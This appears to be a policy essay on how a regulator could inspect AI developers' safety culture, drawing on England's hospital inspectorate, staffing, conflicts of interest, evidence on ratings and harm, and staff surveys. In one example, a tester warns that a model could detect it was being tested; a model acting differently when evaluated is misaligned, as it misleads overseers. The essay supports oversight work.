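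In their proposal for auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. Two inspections a year at Apollo's pace would take about 45 people. That would still be a very small regulator, so the staff time needed is no reason to rule out the idea.

Finding the right people is much harder. Few people know how AI developers build and release models, how to collect evidence that will withstand a challenge from the company, and how to get a nervous employee to talk. Before 2013, the CQC sent two or three of its own inspectors to a hospital, and they often had little experience of hospitals. It then recruited specialist advisers, from board directors to junior doctors and student nurses.

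### Borrowing inspectors from competitors

Many of these advisers are peer reviewers, who work at one trust and join an inspection of another for a few days. They know what a normal ward looks like and which excuses are plausible. But some people whom Boyd and colleagues interviewed thought experienced clinicians gave higher ratings because they knew what a low rating does to staff. The chief executive of one inspected hospital also complained that inspectors judged it by their experience of a very different kind of hospital.

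For an AI developer, the equivalent of a peer reviewer is an employee of a competitor. Curi reports that Elon Musk, who runs one of the companies, suggested a similar idea in September 2026, that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

Confidentiality is the obvious obstacle to using inspectors from rival developers. An inspector who traces a release decision will learn what the model can do, when it will go on sale and perhaps how the company trained it. The inspector can sign an agreement not to repeat any of this, but will still know it after returning to work. Competition law makes the problem worse, because it restricts what rivals may tell each other about matters such as prices and launch plans. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by controlling what peer reviewers see, but this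 would make them less useful.

Conflicts of interest could also bias the grade either way. A reviewer's employer gains if a rival does badly, but the rival's staff will soon inspect the reviewer's own company, so both sides have a reason to be lenient. The CQC can reduce these pressures by sending a reviewer to a distant trust that has no dealings with the reviewer's own. This would be harder with only nine AI companies, because they would inspect one another repeatedly.

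Competitors' employees could still help write the standards and grade invented extracts in training exercises without entering the building. They could also explain to the inspectorate what good practice looks like, without being told anything about a particular company.

### Former employees and professional evaluators

Former employees know almost as much as current ones and no longer work for a rival. They are the obvious people to recruit because most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies, as the commentary in Fortune observes. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models and studies their risks. According to Curi, an Anthropic employee also left recently to work there.

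Very few people could inspect an AI developer. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. Barnes said that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talent limited its growth. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

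The companies are hiring from the same pool. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) cites LinkedIn data that AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in a year. OpenAI advertised up to $325,000 for a data scientist on a safety team, and Anthropic up to $285,000 for an analyst to enforce its usage rules. Neither is a top research job, so METR's higher figure does not show that evaluators outbid developers. It does suggest that an inspectorate on ordinary public-sector pay would have trouble hiring technical staff.

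New laws could use up the supply of qualified auditors before anyone starts to inspect culture. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal for annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. For nine companies with one model each, that would mean 27 risk evaluations a year. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical questions or the related questions about how the companies govern themselves. The shortage of governance expertise matters more for culture inspections, which are mostly about governance. Nat Purser, who works at a non-profit that designs audit standards, thought the staffing problem was serious but "not … insurmountable".

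The main objection to people who have moved from AI companies to evaluation is that they may lack independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the links between AI companies and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, the charities paying for evaluators, and staff moving among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and borrows a good test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

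Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR investigated a security incident this year that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. According to Curi, METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no money from the leading developers. Neither Curi nor Bak-Coleman shows that such a tie changed a finding. But a company that dislikes its grade will bring these ties up, and its critics will do the same if the grade is good.

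Evaluators have written rules to limit conflicts of interest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the forum's more detailed standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a much better salary with the company while assessing it.

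California moved to close that last gap in September 2026, when its governor signed a law that creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill before he signed it, auditors may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The bill also bars audits by anyone whose other interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

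Evaluators' wish to be invited back is harder to regulate. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. This is a common route to regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the organisations they are supposed to check. It can happen without a bribe or even a friendly relationship. Hospital inspectors have less reason to worry because a trust cannot choose a different inspector next time.

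Brundage and colleagues propose the most practical safeguards. They want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and they would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. They accept that many of the best-qualified people own such shares and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction, as long as the arrangement was public.

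They also warn against auditors depending on one client for their income. Other industries often limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual total. A firm whose only clients were nine AI developers paying equal fees would get about 11% from each, which exceeds the 10% limit. This is a good argument for a single inspectorate with its own budget.

### Academics, officials and psychologists

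University researchers are less likely to want a job at the company they are inspecting, and those with tenure can annoy it without risking their jobs. Some already sit on panels that grade AI developers using published documents. But few have seen how a large AI company decides to release a model, and some have the ties that worry Bak-Coleman, whose map includes a university research centre funded by charities linked to effective altruism.

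A government institute could employ inspectors permanently and train them properly, and it would not need to please the companies to stay in business. But according to Irwin, most people who work on independent verification in the United States assume that government would be too slow and too exposed to politics. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that would have government do part of the checking while outside organisations build capacity. Slowness matters less for rating culture than for testing models, because an organisation's habits change more slowly than its software.

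Organisational psychologists have the skills that technical evaluators are most likely to lack. They know how to interview people who are afraid of their managers, and how to tell whether a meeting is a real discussion or a performance. Bank supervisors have used psychologists to examine boards. Psychologists are also much easier to find than AI researchers, and very few of them own shares in an AI developer or hope to work for one.

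### Judging culture without technical knowledge

An inspector with no training in AI could answer many of the questions that matter. For example, the inspector could check whether the company recorded an employee's concern, whether somebody with the authority to delay the launch read it, and whether the employee got an answer and was still on the same team six months later.

Inspection becomes difficult when the inspector has to decide whether the company's answer was good. Suppose a tester warns that a reassuring result may be worthless because the model could detect that it was being tested. A manager replies that the effect is small, and the launch goes ahead. A psychologist can establish that they talked, that the manager wrote down a reason and that nobody punished the tester. But to judge whether the manager took the warning seriously, the psychologist also needs some idea of whether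 the reason was sound. Otherwise, the company could earn a high grade for an answer that was polite, well documented and wrong. Even experts may disagree about whether the reason was sound, and Cotra worries that assessors have to rely on judgement that outsiders cannot check.

Technical and organisational knowledge also overlap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, for many risks, the way a company runs and supervises a model matters as much as the model's own properties. One of its examples is whether a company's monitoring covers everywhere the model is used. An inspector needs technical help to find a gap in that monitoring, and organisational skill to find out whether engineers knew about the gap but thought it pointless to complain.

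A mixed team would be sensible. Someone with regulatory experience could lead it, with one or two psychologists to run most of the interviews and two technical advisers who have never worked for the company. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that, for audits in general, large professional firms and specialist AI organisations work together under one lead auditor. The technical advisers would have to join the important interviews, because an inspector who doesn't understand an answer can't ask the right follow-up question.

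If a third of the original 810 person-days were technical work, nine inspections would need 270 days of it a year, a little more than one full-time job. The inspectorate would want perhaps ten or twelve part-time advisers, so that none of them had to inspect a former employer or a company where a friend or spouse works. These advisers would be hard to find while Massachusetts, California and the companies are all looking for the same people, but a national system for testing models would need far more of them.

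## Whether ratings track harm, and what changes with only a few companies

Even a well-staffed team whose members agree with one another could give grades that have little to do with whether anyone gets hurt. Researchers can check for this in English hospitals because there are well over a hundred trusts and many measures of actual harm or benefit, such as deaths or falls. Some researchers have tried to predict CQC ratings from data from before the inspection, and others have looked for a drop in harm afterwards. Most found little or nothing. There are too few AI developers to run most of these tests on them, so people would need some other reason to trust a culture rating.

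### Predicting a rating from 150 indicators

From 2013 the CQC used a tool called Intelligent Monitoring to identify the trusts most likely to be giving poor care. It combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistleblowers' reports, surveys of staff and patients, and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. On each indicator, a trust got no points for no evidence of risk, one for risk and two for elevated risk. The CQC added up the points and divided them by the worst possible total, so a trust with 15 points on 150 indicators had a risk score of 5%. It then sorted the trusts into six bands.

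*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections of 90 trusts. It counted trusts in the top three bands as high-risk, or predicted to perform poorly, and ratings of "requires improvement" or "inadequate" as poor. The tool sorted 49 of the 103 correctly (47.6%). Inspectors gave a poor rating to 39 of the 50 high-risk trusts (78%) and to 43 of the 53 low-risk ones (81%).

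The tool sorted 47.6% of trusts correctly, which is about as good as chance. Comparing that with a coin toss's 50% is slightly unfair, because inspectors gave 82 trusts a poor rating and the tool put only 50 in the high-risk group. It could therefore have sorted at most 71 trusts correctly, or 69%. Choosing the 50 at random would have sorted about 49% correctly.

It did a little better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 27 in the highest band, inspectors rated six "inadequate" (22%), compared with seven of the other 76 (9%). That gap could easily be due to chance. More importantly, seven of the 13 inadequate trusts, the ones a regulator most needs to find, were outside the highest band.

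Griffiths and colleagues suspected that the tool might be too simple, since it gave flu vaccination the same weight as deaths. Some combination of the indicators might still predict the ratings. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) looked for one in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, using the first inspections of all 156 acute trusts. Gaps in the data left 57 indicators for 120 trusts. They used a regression to find the weights that best explained the ratings of the first half of the trusts to be inspected, then used those weights to predict the ratings of the second half.

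The model got every overall rating right in the first half but only 24% right in the second, one percentage point more than chance. It was overfitted. With 57 indicators and about 60 trusts, a regression can reproduce almost any set of results, including chance patterns that don't recur. Machine-learning methods produced no useful model either.

The result for leadership was just as poor. The model predicted 44% of the later leadership ratings correctly, but most trusts get one of the two middle grades, so guessing one of those would often be right too. Allen and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa, which was −0.08 for leadership. Weighted kappa measures agreement and, like the alpha used to test inspectors, is zero when agreement is no better than chance.

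The test was hard because most of the good and outstanding ratings came in the second half of the programme, so the model was trained on a lower-rated group of trusts than the one it had to predict. The CQC's points system had also discarded a lot of information. On the safety indicators, 94% of the scores were zero, although inspectors later found large differences in safety.

These studies matter because they compare inspectors' judgements with a large body of independent data on the same organisations, and the two hardly match. An AI inspectorate would not need a tool to choose which companies to visit, since it could visit them all.

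### What a mismatch means

Inspectors may have given the wrong ratings, the indicators may have been poor, or the ratings and indicators may both have been accurate but measured different things. The studies can't show which explanation is right.

Inaccurate ratings are probably not the whole explanation, because groups of inspectors agreed fairly well when they graded the same written evidence. The indicators also have obvious faults. Most were averages for a whole trust, which can hide one dangerous ward among twenty safe ones. They also covered a single point in time, so a trust that was improving looked the same as one that was getting worse. The CQC warned in its 2017 review that death rates can mislead, and said it had seen trusts falsely reassured by good ones.

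The third explanation is the most attractive to anyone who wants to rate culture. A leadership inspection is supposed to find problems that the statistics miss, such as a consultant whom nurses are afraid to contradict. If indicators could predict the rating perfectly, inspections would be unnecessary. But someone could defend a worthless rating with the same argument. It is convincing only if the rating's designers name in advance at least one independent measure that the rating should match.

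Researchers have found a match between ratings and residents' quality of life in care homes. For *A cross-sectional study exploring the relationship between regulator quality ratings* (2019), Towers, Palmer and colleagues spent two to four days in each of 34 homes in the south-east of England, watching daily life and interviewing staff, families and residents who were able to talk to them. They then scored the quality of life of 293 residents on eight aspects, including food, safety, dignity and control over the day. After adjusting for dementia and other differences between residents, they found that quality of life was about 9.5% better in homes that the CQC rated good or outstanding than in those it rated as requiring improvement.

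This is evidence that CQC inspectors can recognise something that matters to residents, but it has limits. Only 29% of invited homes took part, and none was rated "inadequate" at the time of the analysis. The ratings were public, so the researchers may have known them. The homes also averaged 50 beds, small enough for an inspector to see most of what goes on. A hospital trust or an AI developer with thousands of staff is much harder to observe.

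Hospital accreditation, in which an outside body checks a hospital against a set of standards, also provides some evidence that ratings can track harm. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies that reported better results for patients, five that reported no benefit and none that reported overall harm. In some of the studies, hospitals that complied better with the standards had lower death rates. Those hospitals may have been better run to begin with, but that matters less here because a rating can track harm without reducing it. The larger problem is that the favourable evidence on deaths came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and other studies found no such relationship.

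Narrow, technical ratings can also fail to track patient outcomes. *Lack of associations between hospital rating and outcomes in patients* (Aspberg, Kahan and Johansson, 2024) examined the scores that a Swedish national register gives hospitals for treating heart attacks and related conditions. The study included every Swedish patient admitted with these conditions in two periods between 2006 and 2017. The scores had no association with deaths and little or none with readmissions. If a score for treating one group of diseases doesn't track deaths among those patients, it would be optimistic to expect a broad grade for culture to track harm.

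### The CQC's claim about leadership and care

When the CQC announced the Leeds rating, it repeated its claim that leadership correlates strongly with quality of care. It gave no figure and cited no study in the announcement, which Harrogate News carried. The claim is most likely based on results in the CQC's *Most people are receiving good care* (2015). Of the services the CQC had rated good or outstanding overall, 94% were also rated good or outstanding for leadership, and of those it had rated inadequate overall, 84% were also rated inadequate for leadership.

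These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the overall rating already included leadership. A hospital could normally be weak on only one of the five questions and still be rated "good" overall. If that weakness was no more likely to be in leadership than in any other area, at least 80% of good hospitals would be rated good for leadership through arithmetic alone. The same inspectors also judged all five questions on the same visit, so one strong impression could affect every answer.

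The CQC had one comparison that avoids this circularity. Trusts with higher ratings tended to have smaller deficits, and inspectors don't determine the deficits. But this is evidence about money, and having more of it may make good care easier to provide. When CQC (2025) announced its leadership rating of St George's, a London trust, that October, it described the single rating without mentioning a correlation, perhaps only because it was still consulting on the policy.

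Better evidence on leadership comes from research that didn't use CQC ratings. *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality* (Salehnejad, Ali and Proudlove, 2022) followed 133 English acute trusts for five years. Its outcome was the standard NHS mortality ratio, which divides the number of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving by the number expected from their age, illnesses and other characteristics. The ratio is scaled so that 100 is average. The study measured management from the previous year's NHS staff survey, using questions such as whether senior managers act on feedback from staff.

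Trusts with better-managed staff had lower mortality. For each extra percentage point of staff who answered the main management questions positively, the mortality ratio was about 0.8 points lower. The researchers then used a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two to separate high mortality from low. In the best group, jobs were clear and well designed, and more than 34% of staff agreed that senior managers acted on feedback. After adjustment for factors such as staffing and workload, this group's mortality ratio was almost 11 points lower than that of the other trusts. If management caused the difference, which Salehnejad and colleagues were careful not to claim, there would be nearly 13,000 fewer deaths a year if all trusts did as well.

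The figure of 13,000 is weak evidence. The researchers searched the data for the best cut-offs and then tested them on the same data, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The best group contained only 8% of the observations, and its advantage doubled after the adjustments, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. Salehnejad and colleagues also mention an earlier study that added up staff survey scores more simply and found no link with mortality. In another study, by Mannion and colleagues, trusts with more competent boards had stronger safety cultures but no better record on deaths or infections.

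Still, this research supports the most important part of a culture rating for AI developers, which is whether senior people act on what staff tell them. It suggests that this may be connected with deaths in hospitals, but it doesn't show that an inspector's grade captures the connection.

### Whether harm fell after inspections

An inspection might reduce harm even if the resulting rating doesn't predict it, by frightening people into doing better or helping them improve. *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) tested this with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before and after an event. The study covered 150 of England's 155 acute trusts, excluding five with missing data. Its outcomes were falls that harmed patients and pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position.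 Trained staff counted both on one day each month.

Between September 2013 and September 2014, the CQC inspected 66 of these trusts with its new, larger teams and 46 under its old system. The remaining 38 had no inspection in that period and served as a comparison. The researchers gave them an imaginary inspection date in November 2013.

Harmful falls were already becoming rarer everywhere. In trusts that got the new CQC inspections, the rate had been dropping by about 2 per 10,000 patients each month, and afterwards it dropped by only 0.4. The monthly improvement also shrank in trusts with no inspection, from 2.5 to 0.6. Pressure ulcers followed a similar pattern. Inspection probably didn't cause the slowdown, but there is no sign that it produced an improvement either.

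Better reporting could have hidden an improvement in safety. Castro-Avila and colleagues cite a study of patients' notes which found that routine systems recorded about 56% of falls and 23% of pressure ulcers. If an inspection persuaded staff to record 70% of falls instead of 56%, the official figure would rise by a quarter even if the number of falls stayed the same. Falls and pressure ulcers also depend mainly on nursing, and inspections might have helped in other ways. The inspection study is still the best test of its kind, and it gives the CQC no evidence that its expensive new inspections made patients safer on either measure. In a 2017 survey by NHS Providers, 38% of managers thought the benefits of inspection justified the cost and 38% did not.

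### Nine companies instead of 150

All these studies had enough hospitals to distinguish a real pattern from chance. Correlations range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship, but unrelated measures can still show some correlation by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. With 150 organisations, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough. With nine it has to reach 0.67, and with five, 0.88.

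Suppose the true correlation between culture grades and harm is 0.3, which would be useful to know about. A study of 150 organisations would detect it about 96% of the time, but a study of nine would detect it only about 12% of the time. Any significant result from the smaller study would also overstate the correlation, because only an estimate more than twice the true value would reach significance. A study of nine AI developers would therefore be weak evidence about the rating, whether or not it found a correlation.

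Using rankings doesn't solve the problem of having so few companies. Suppose researchers rank five companies by culture and then by harm. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, so if culture and harm were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be 2 in 120, or 1.7%. If just two neighbouring companies change places, the chance of a result at least that strong rises to 8.3%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so only a perfect match would count as evidence for the rating.

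Waiting a few years for more data helps less than it seems to. Three years of results from nine companies make 27 observations, but a company that is careful this year will probably be careful next year. Salehnejad and colleagues found that a hospital trust's mortality ratio in one year strongly predicted its ratio the next year. If AI developers' grades and harms were equally stable, the 27 observations would provide about as much information as one year of results from a dozen companies.

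Catastrophes are even harder to study because there may be none to count. Suppose nine companies operate for three years without one. If each company's true risk were 11% a year, they would have about three catastrophes in that time on average, but there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rules out only risks above about 11% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out risks above 1% a year would take 33 years without a catastrophe at any of the nine companies.

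Even that assumes that the risk stays constant and that each company's risk is independent of the others'. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because the models keep getting more capable and the companies build them in similar ways. A long clean record with weak models would be weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

### Harms that could be counted

Smaller harms are more common, and an inspectorate could count some of them, most obviously reported incidents. Hospitals have far more experience with this than AI developers do, and that experience is discouraging.

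Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals. The reporting rate, measured per 100 admissions, had no significant relationship with mortality or patients' satisfaction. It was higher where staff said their hospital trust encouraged reporting, and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.18), but they link a better culture to more recorded incidents, not fewer. Howell and colleagues recommended against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

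Differences in reporting could easily reverse a comparison between two AI developers. Suppose one has 100 safety incidents in a year and its staff report 60. Another has 200, but its staff report only 30 because the last person to report one lost a promotion. Judged by reports, the second company looks twice as safe, even though it had twice as many incidents. A legal duty to report serious incidents would narrow the gap, but someone would still have to notice each incident and admit that it was serious.

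It is also unclear what to divide the number by for AI developers. Hospitals can use admissions, but an AI developer might have a billion conversations with the public and a few hundred internal experiments, and one of those experiments could be more dangerous than all the conversations.

Security breaches are harder to keep quiet when the intruder publishes or sells what was stolen, and they matter a great deal if the thief gets a copy of the model itself. But a breach depends on the attacker as well as the company, and the developer with the best model will attract the most skilled attackers. A company that doesn't look for intruders will also find fewer of them. Investigating whether an employee had pointed out the weakness beforehand, and how the company responded, would reveal more about safety culture than counting breaches. Investigating each breach is feasible when there are only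 a few.

Lawsuits have the advantage that the company doesn't decide whether to report them. However, they take years, and they reflect how many customers and how much money the company has, as well as its conduct. Many, such as copyright disputes, have nothing to do with safety culture. In the hospital data, trusts with more legal claims per bed also reported more harm to patients. Howell and colleagues suggested that staff may record incidents more carefully when they expect the patient to sue, so this link may partly reflect differences in reporting.

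Of these measures, broken commitments come closest to measuring culture. If a company promises to finish certain tests before each release, an inspector can check the dates. The inspector can do this before anyone is hurt, using the company's own promise as the standard. But counting broken commitments favors companies that promise little or nothing, because those that promise a lot will sometimes fall short. A company can also rewrite a promise shortly before breaking it, so inspectors would have to keep the old versions and count a late change as a possible breach.

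Inspectors would naturally mark a company down for broken promises. If researchers then found that companies with bad grades had broken more promises, the finding would only reflect how the grades were assigned. The CQC's correlation had this problem. The AI inspectorate could avoid it by publishing its grades first and counting only the promises that companies broke in the following year.

Hospital research also suggests a better measure than any of these. Researchers discovered how much went unreported by comparing patients' notes with the official reports. One such study, cited by Howell and colleagues, found that the national reporting system captured only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. An AI inspectorate could do something similar by having its technical advisers look for safety problems in a random sample of a developer's internal test records, then check how many of those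 problems staff had reported. If the advisers found 40 problems, it would be a good sign if staff had reported 30 of them and a very bad sign if they had reported only two.

This measure rewards honesty, because a company scores better when its staff report more of what goes wrong. It would need deep access and advisers who can recognise a problem in somebody else's records. It would also miss anything the company never recorded.

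### Grading one company at a time

A culture rating can judge each organisation against a written standard rather than rank it against others. The CQC compares each trust with descriptions of good and bad leadership, so in principle every trust in England could be rated outstanding. Similarly, an inspector who finds that an AI developer ignored 40 written warnings can tell that this is bad without looking at eight other companies. On this view, having only a few companies undermines research that compares them, but the rating never depended on that research.

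One advantage of having only nine companies is that a regulator can study each of them far more closely than the CQC can study a trust, and a single company contains plenty of evidence. If inspectors took a random sample of 200 concerns from the thousands that staff had raised and found that 50 never got an answer, the true share of unanswered concerns would probably be between 19% and 31%. That would be a solid finding about the company, and comparing it with a competitor would not make the finding much more certain. Inspectors could also follow several release decisions from start to finish to see whether the same manager overruled the same team each time.

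The inspectorate could also test whether its visits change anything. It could inspect the first nine companies in random order and collect monthly figures from all of them on how quickly staff got answers. If each company improved after its own visit while those still waiting did not, the visits would be the likely reason. If they all improved together, the cause was probably something else, as with the falls in English hospitals. Waiting companies might prepare early, which would make the effect of the visits harder to detect, but the inspectorate would still learn much more than from a single comparison of the nine companies' grades.

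None of this would prove that a company with a better grade is less likely to cause a catastrophe, since even a careful company can miss a danger. It also wouldn't show where to draw the line between grades. Answering 90% of concerns is presumably better than answering 75%, but an inspectorate couldn't use data on AI developers to work out how much safer it makes them, or whether it matters more than the board's independence. The people who write the standard would have to rely on argument and on experience from other industries.

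How much this matters depends on what the grade is for. A government could reasonably order a company to answer its testers' warnings without knowing exactly how much risk that removes, because ignoring them is bad conduct in any case. An insurer setting a premium would need to know much more, as would a government considering whether to let companies with an "outstanding" grade release more dangerous models.

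## What staff surveys and public documents reveal about culture

An outside body can learn about an organisation's culture without visiting, by surveying all its employees or by reading what the organisation and the press have published. England surveys its hospital staff on a very large scale, while outsiders who grade AI developers rely mostly on documents.

### What 766,285 NHS staff said

Picker, an independent charity, runs the NHS Staff Survey for NHS England. Every trust must take part, and every eligible employee, from consultants to porters, gets an invitation. In autumn 2025 Picker invited about 1.5 million people at 206 trusts and 32 other NHS organisations, and 766,285 answered.

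The NHS Staff Survey (2026) includes four questions about speaking up. In the results published in March, 71% of trust staff said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 60% and 48%. All four figures were the lowest in five years. Responses varied widely by type of trust, with 70% of staff at community trusts feeling safe to speak up about anything, compared with 54% at ambulance trusts.

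The campaign group Patient Safety Learning noted that, in the same results, 86% of staff said their organisation encouraged them to report errors and near misses, but 41% could not say that it treated people fairly afterwards. Anyone can check a trust's policies to see whether it encourages reporting, but finding out whether staff believe that encouragement requires asking them.

About half of the people invited did not answer, so the 60% figure could be far off. The true figure would be about 30% if none of those people felt safe to speak up, and about 80% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who distrust their employer may well distrust a survey about it too.

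### Comparing the answers with ratings and deaths

The CQC's 2017 review of acute hospitals called the staff survey one of the most reliable predictors of the quality of a trust's leadership and care. At trusts with better ratings, fewer staff reported harassment and more would recommend the trust to others. The review also used a 2016 league table that combined survey answers with data on incident reporting. Of the trusts in the table's "significant concerns" group, 92% had an overall CQC rating of "requires improvement" or "inadequate", compared with 67% of all acute trusts.

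The Health Service Journal (HSJ) also reported a comparison of the CQC's ratings with the 2016 survey. At inadequate trusts, 34% of staff had seen a potentially harmful error, near miss or incident in the previous month, compared with 30% at trusts that required improvement and 27% at outstanding ones. Bullying by colleagues was nine percentage points more common at inadequate trusts than at outstanding ones.

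The figure for staff reporting the harm they saw was 89.8% at inadequate trusts, 89.7% at outstanding ones and slightly higher at the trusts in between, so a regulator could not use this question alone to tell the best trusts from the worst. These results barely support HSJ's introductory statement that staff at inadequate trusts were less likely to report harm.

The difference in how much harm staff saw could also depend on one or two unusual trusts, because only nine were rated inadequate and five outstanding. When the CQC compared trusts' safety ratings with the previous year's survey, it found very little difference between ratings in how often staff saw or reported harm.

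These comparisons are also partly circular, because the CQC uses the survey to help decide what to inspect, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*. Inspectors who already know that a trust's staff feel bullied will ask about bullying, so their rating is not independent of the survey.

Death rates are a more independent check. *How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality* (Borrelli, Birch and Spencer, 2023) compared answers to the Friends and Family Test with the standard NHS mortality ratio at 128 acute hospital providers in England over three years. The Friends and Family Test asks staff and patients how likely they would be to recommend the organisation to friends and family who needed care. The staff answers came from a separate short survey in three quarters of each year and from the NHS Staff Survey in the remaining quarter.

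Hospitals recommended by a larger share of their staff had lower mortality, but the relationship was very weak. The model explained about 4% of the variation in the mortality ratio. Its coefficient appears to mean that a hospital recommended by ten percentage points more of its staff had a mortality ratio only about 0.3% lower. Patients' recommendations had no significant relationship with mortality. One possible reason is that nearly all patients were positive (95.5% recommended their hospital, against 76.8% of staff), which left little difference between hospitals to detect.

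In this study, an average of 19% of staff answered the short Friends and Family Test, but 44% answered in the quarter when it was part of the main NHS survey. In that quarter, 70% said they would recommend their hospital, compared with 80% in the spring. Borrelli and colleagues suggest that less satisfied staff may have ignored the short survey. If only a fifth of an AI developer's employees answered a survey, a very positive result would deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

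### Why inspectors need a second opinion

A staff survey can reveal that an inspection went wrong, even though a general question about recommending the hospital is a poor predictor of deaths. Inspectors on a three-day visit can talk to only a small share of a trust's staff, and managers may influence who attends a focus group. A survey reaches everyone, including people on the night shift. It also uses the same wording everywhere, so a strict or lenient inspector can't affect the result.

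An employee answering a survey can tick "disagree" without explaining why, and nobody can ask a follow-up question. Inspectors can ask what happened and check the answer against the records. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a large disagreement between them is informative. If inspectors praised a company's openness and only 35% of its staff felt safe to speak up, either the inspectors met the wrong people or the staff were unhappy about something the inspectors did not consider.

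This check works best if the inspectors have not seen the survey answers. An AI inspectorate could have a separate body run the survey and withhold the results until the inspectors had written down a provisional grade. But survey results also help inspectors decide which teams to visit. As a compromise, the separate body could give them the answers to half of the questions beforehand and keep the other half for the check.

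### A survey of AI developers' staff

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, already treats a staff survey as good practice. Its standard is at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NHS would just meet that standard for concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but not for concerns in general. The Future of Life Institute lists no such survey for any of the nine companies in its summer 2026 index. Some may well run one privately, but outsiders can't compare or check unpublished results.

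Independence would be the easiest requirement to meet. A body like Picker would write the questions and hold the individual answers, and the company would get only the totals. This body would still need a full list of employees, which only the company has. Without that list, it would have to post a questionnaire online, and the people who answered would probably be those with the strongest feelings.

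Anonymity is harder, because the teams that matter most for safety may have only a few members. Withholding the results of small teams is not enough. Suppose a research division of 30 people has two teams, one of 24 and one of six. The survey body reports that 60% of the division (18 people) and 71% of the larger team (17 people) feel safe to speak up, but withholds the smaller team's result. The smaller team's manager can subtract and learn that only one of the six feels safe. To prevent this, the survey body would have to withhold the larger team's result as well, or combine several years of answers.

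Written comments could reveal who wrote them, because people have recognisable styles and an AI developer has both its employees' past messages and software that is very good at comparing texts. The survey body could summarise the comments and never pass on the originals.

Survey researchers can ask the most sensitive questions using a technique called randomised response. Each employee privately tosses a coin, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the total can still be used to estimate the true figure. If 60% of staff answer "yes" when asked whether a manager has discouraged them from raising a safety concern, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10 percentage points came from the half who answered truthfully, so the true figure is about 20%. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct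 question would be, because with 400 answers the coin tosses alone could move it by about nine points either way. For a team of six, the method would be useless.

Legal agreements could also keep people from answering. Some employers have departing staff sign non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta is enforcing such an agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. One company told the Institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public statements but made exceptions for reports to regulators or within the company. Those exceptions would not cover a survey run by a charity, so each company would have to promise in writing that answering the survey breaks no agreement. The promise should cover people who left in the past year, because a survey of current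 staff misses those who left because they were unhappy.

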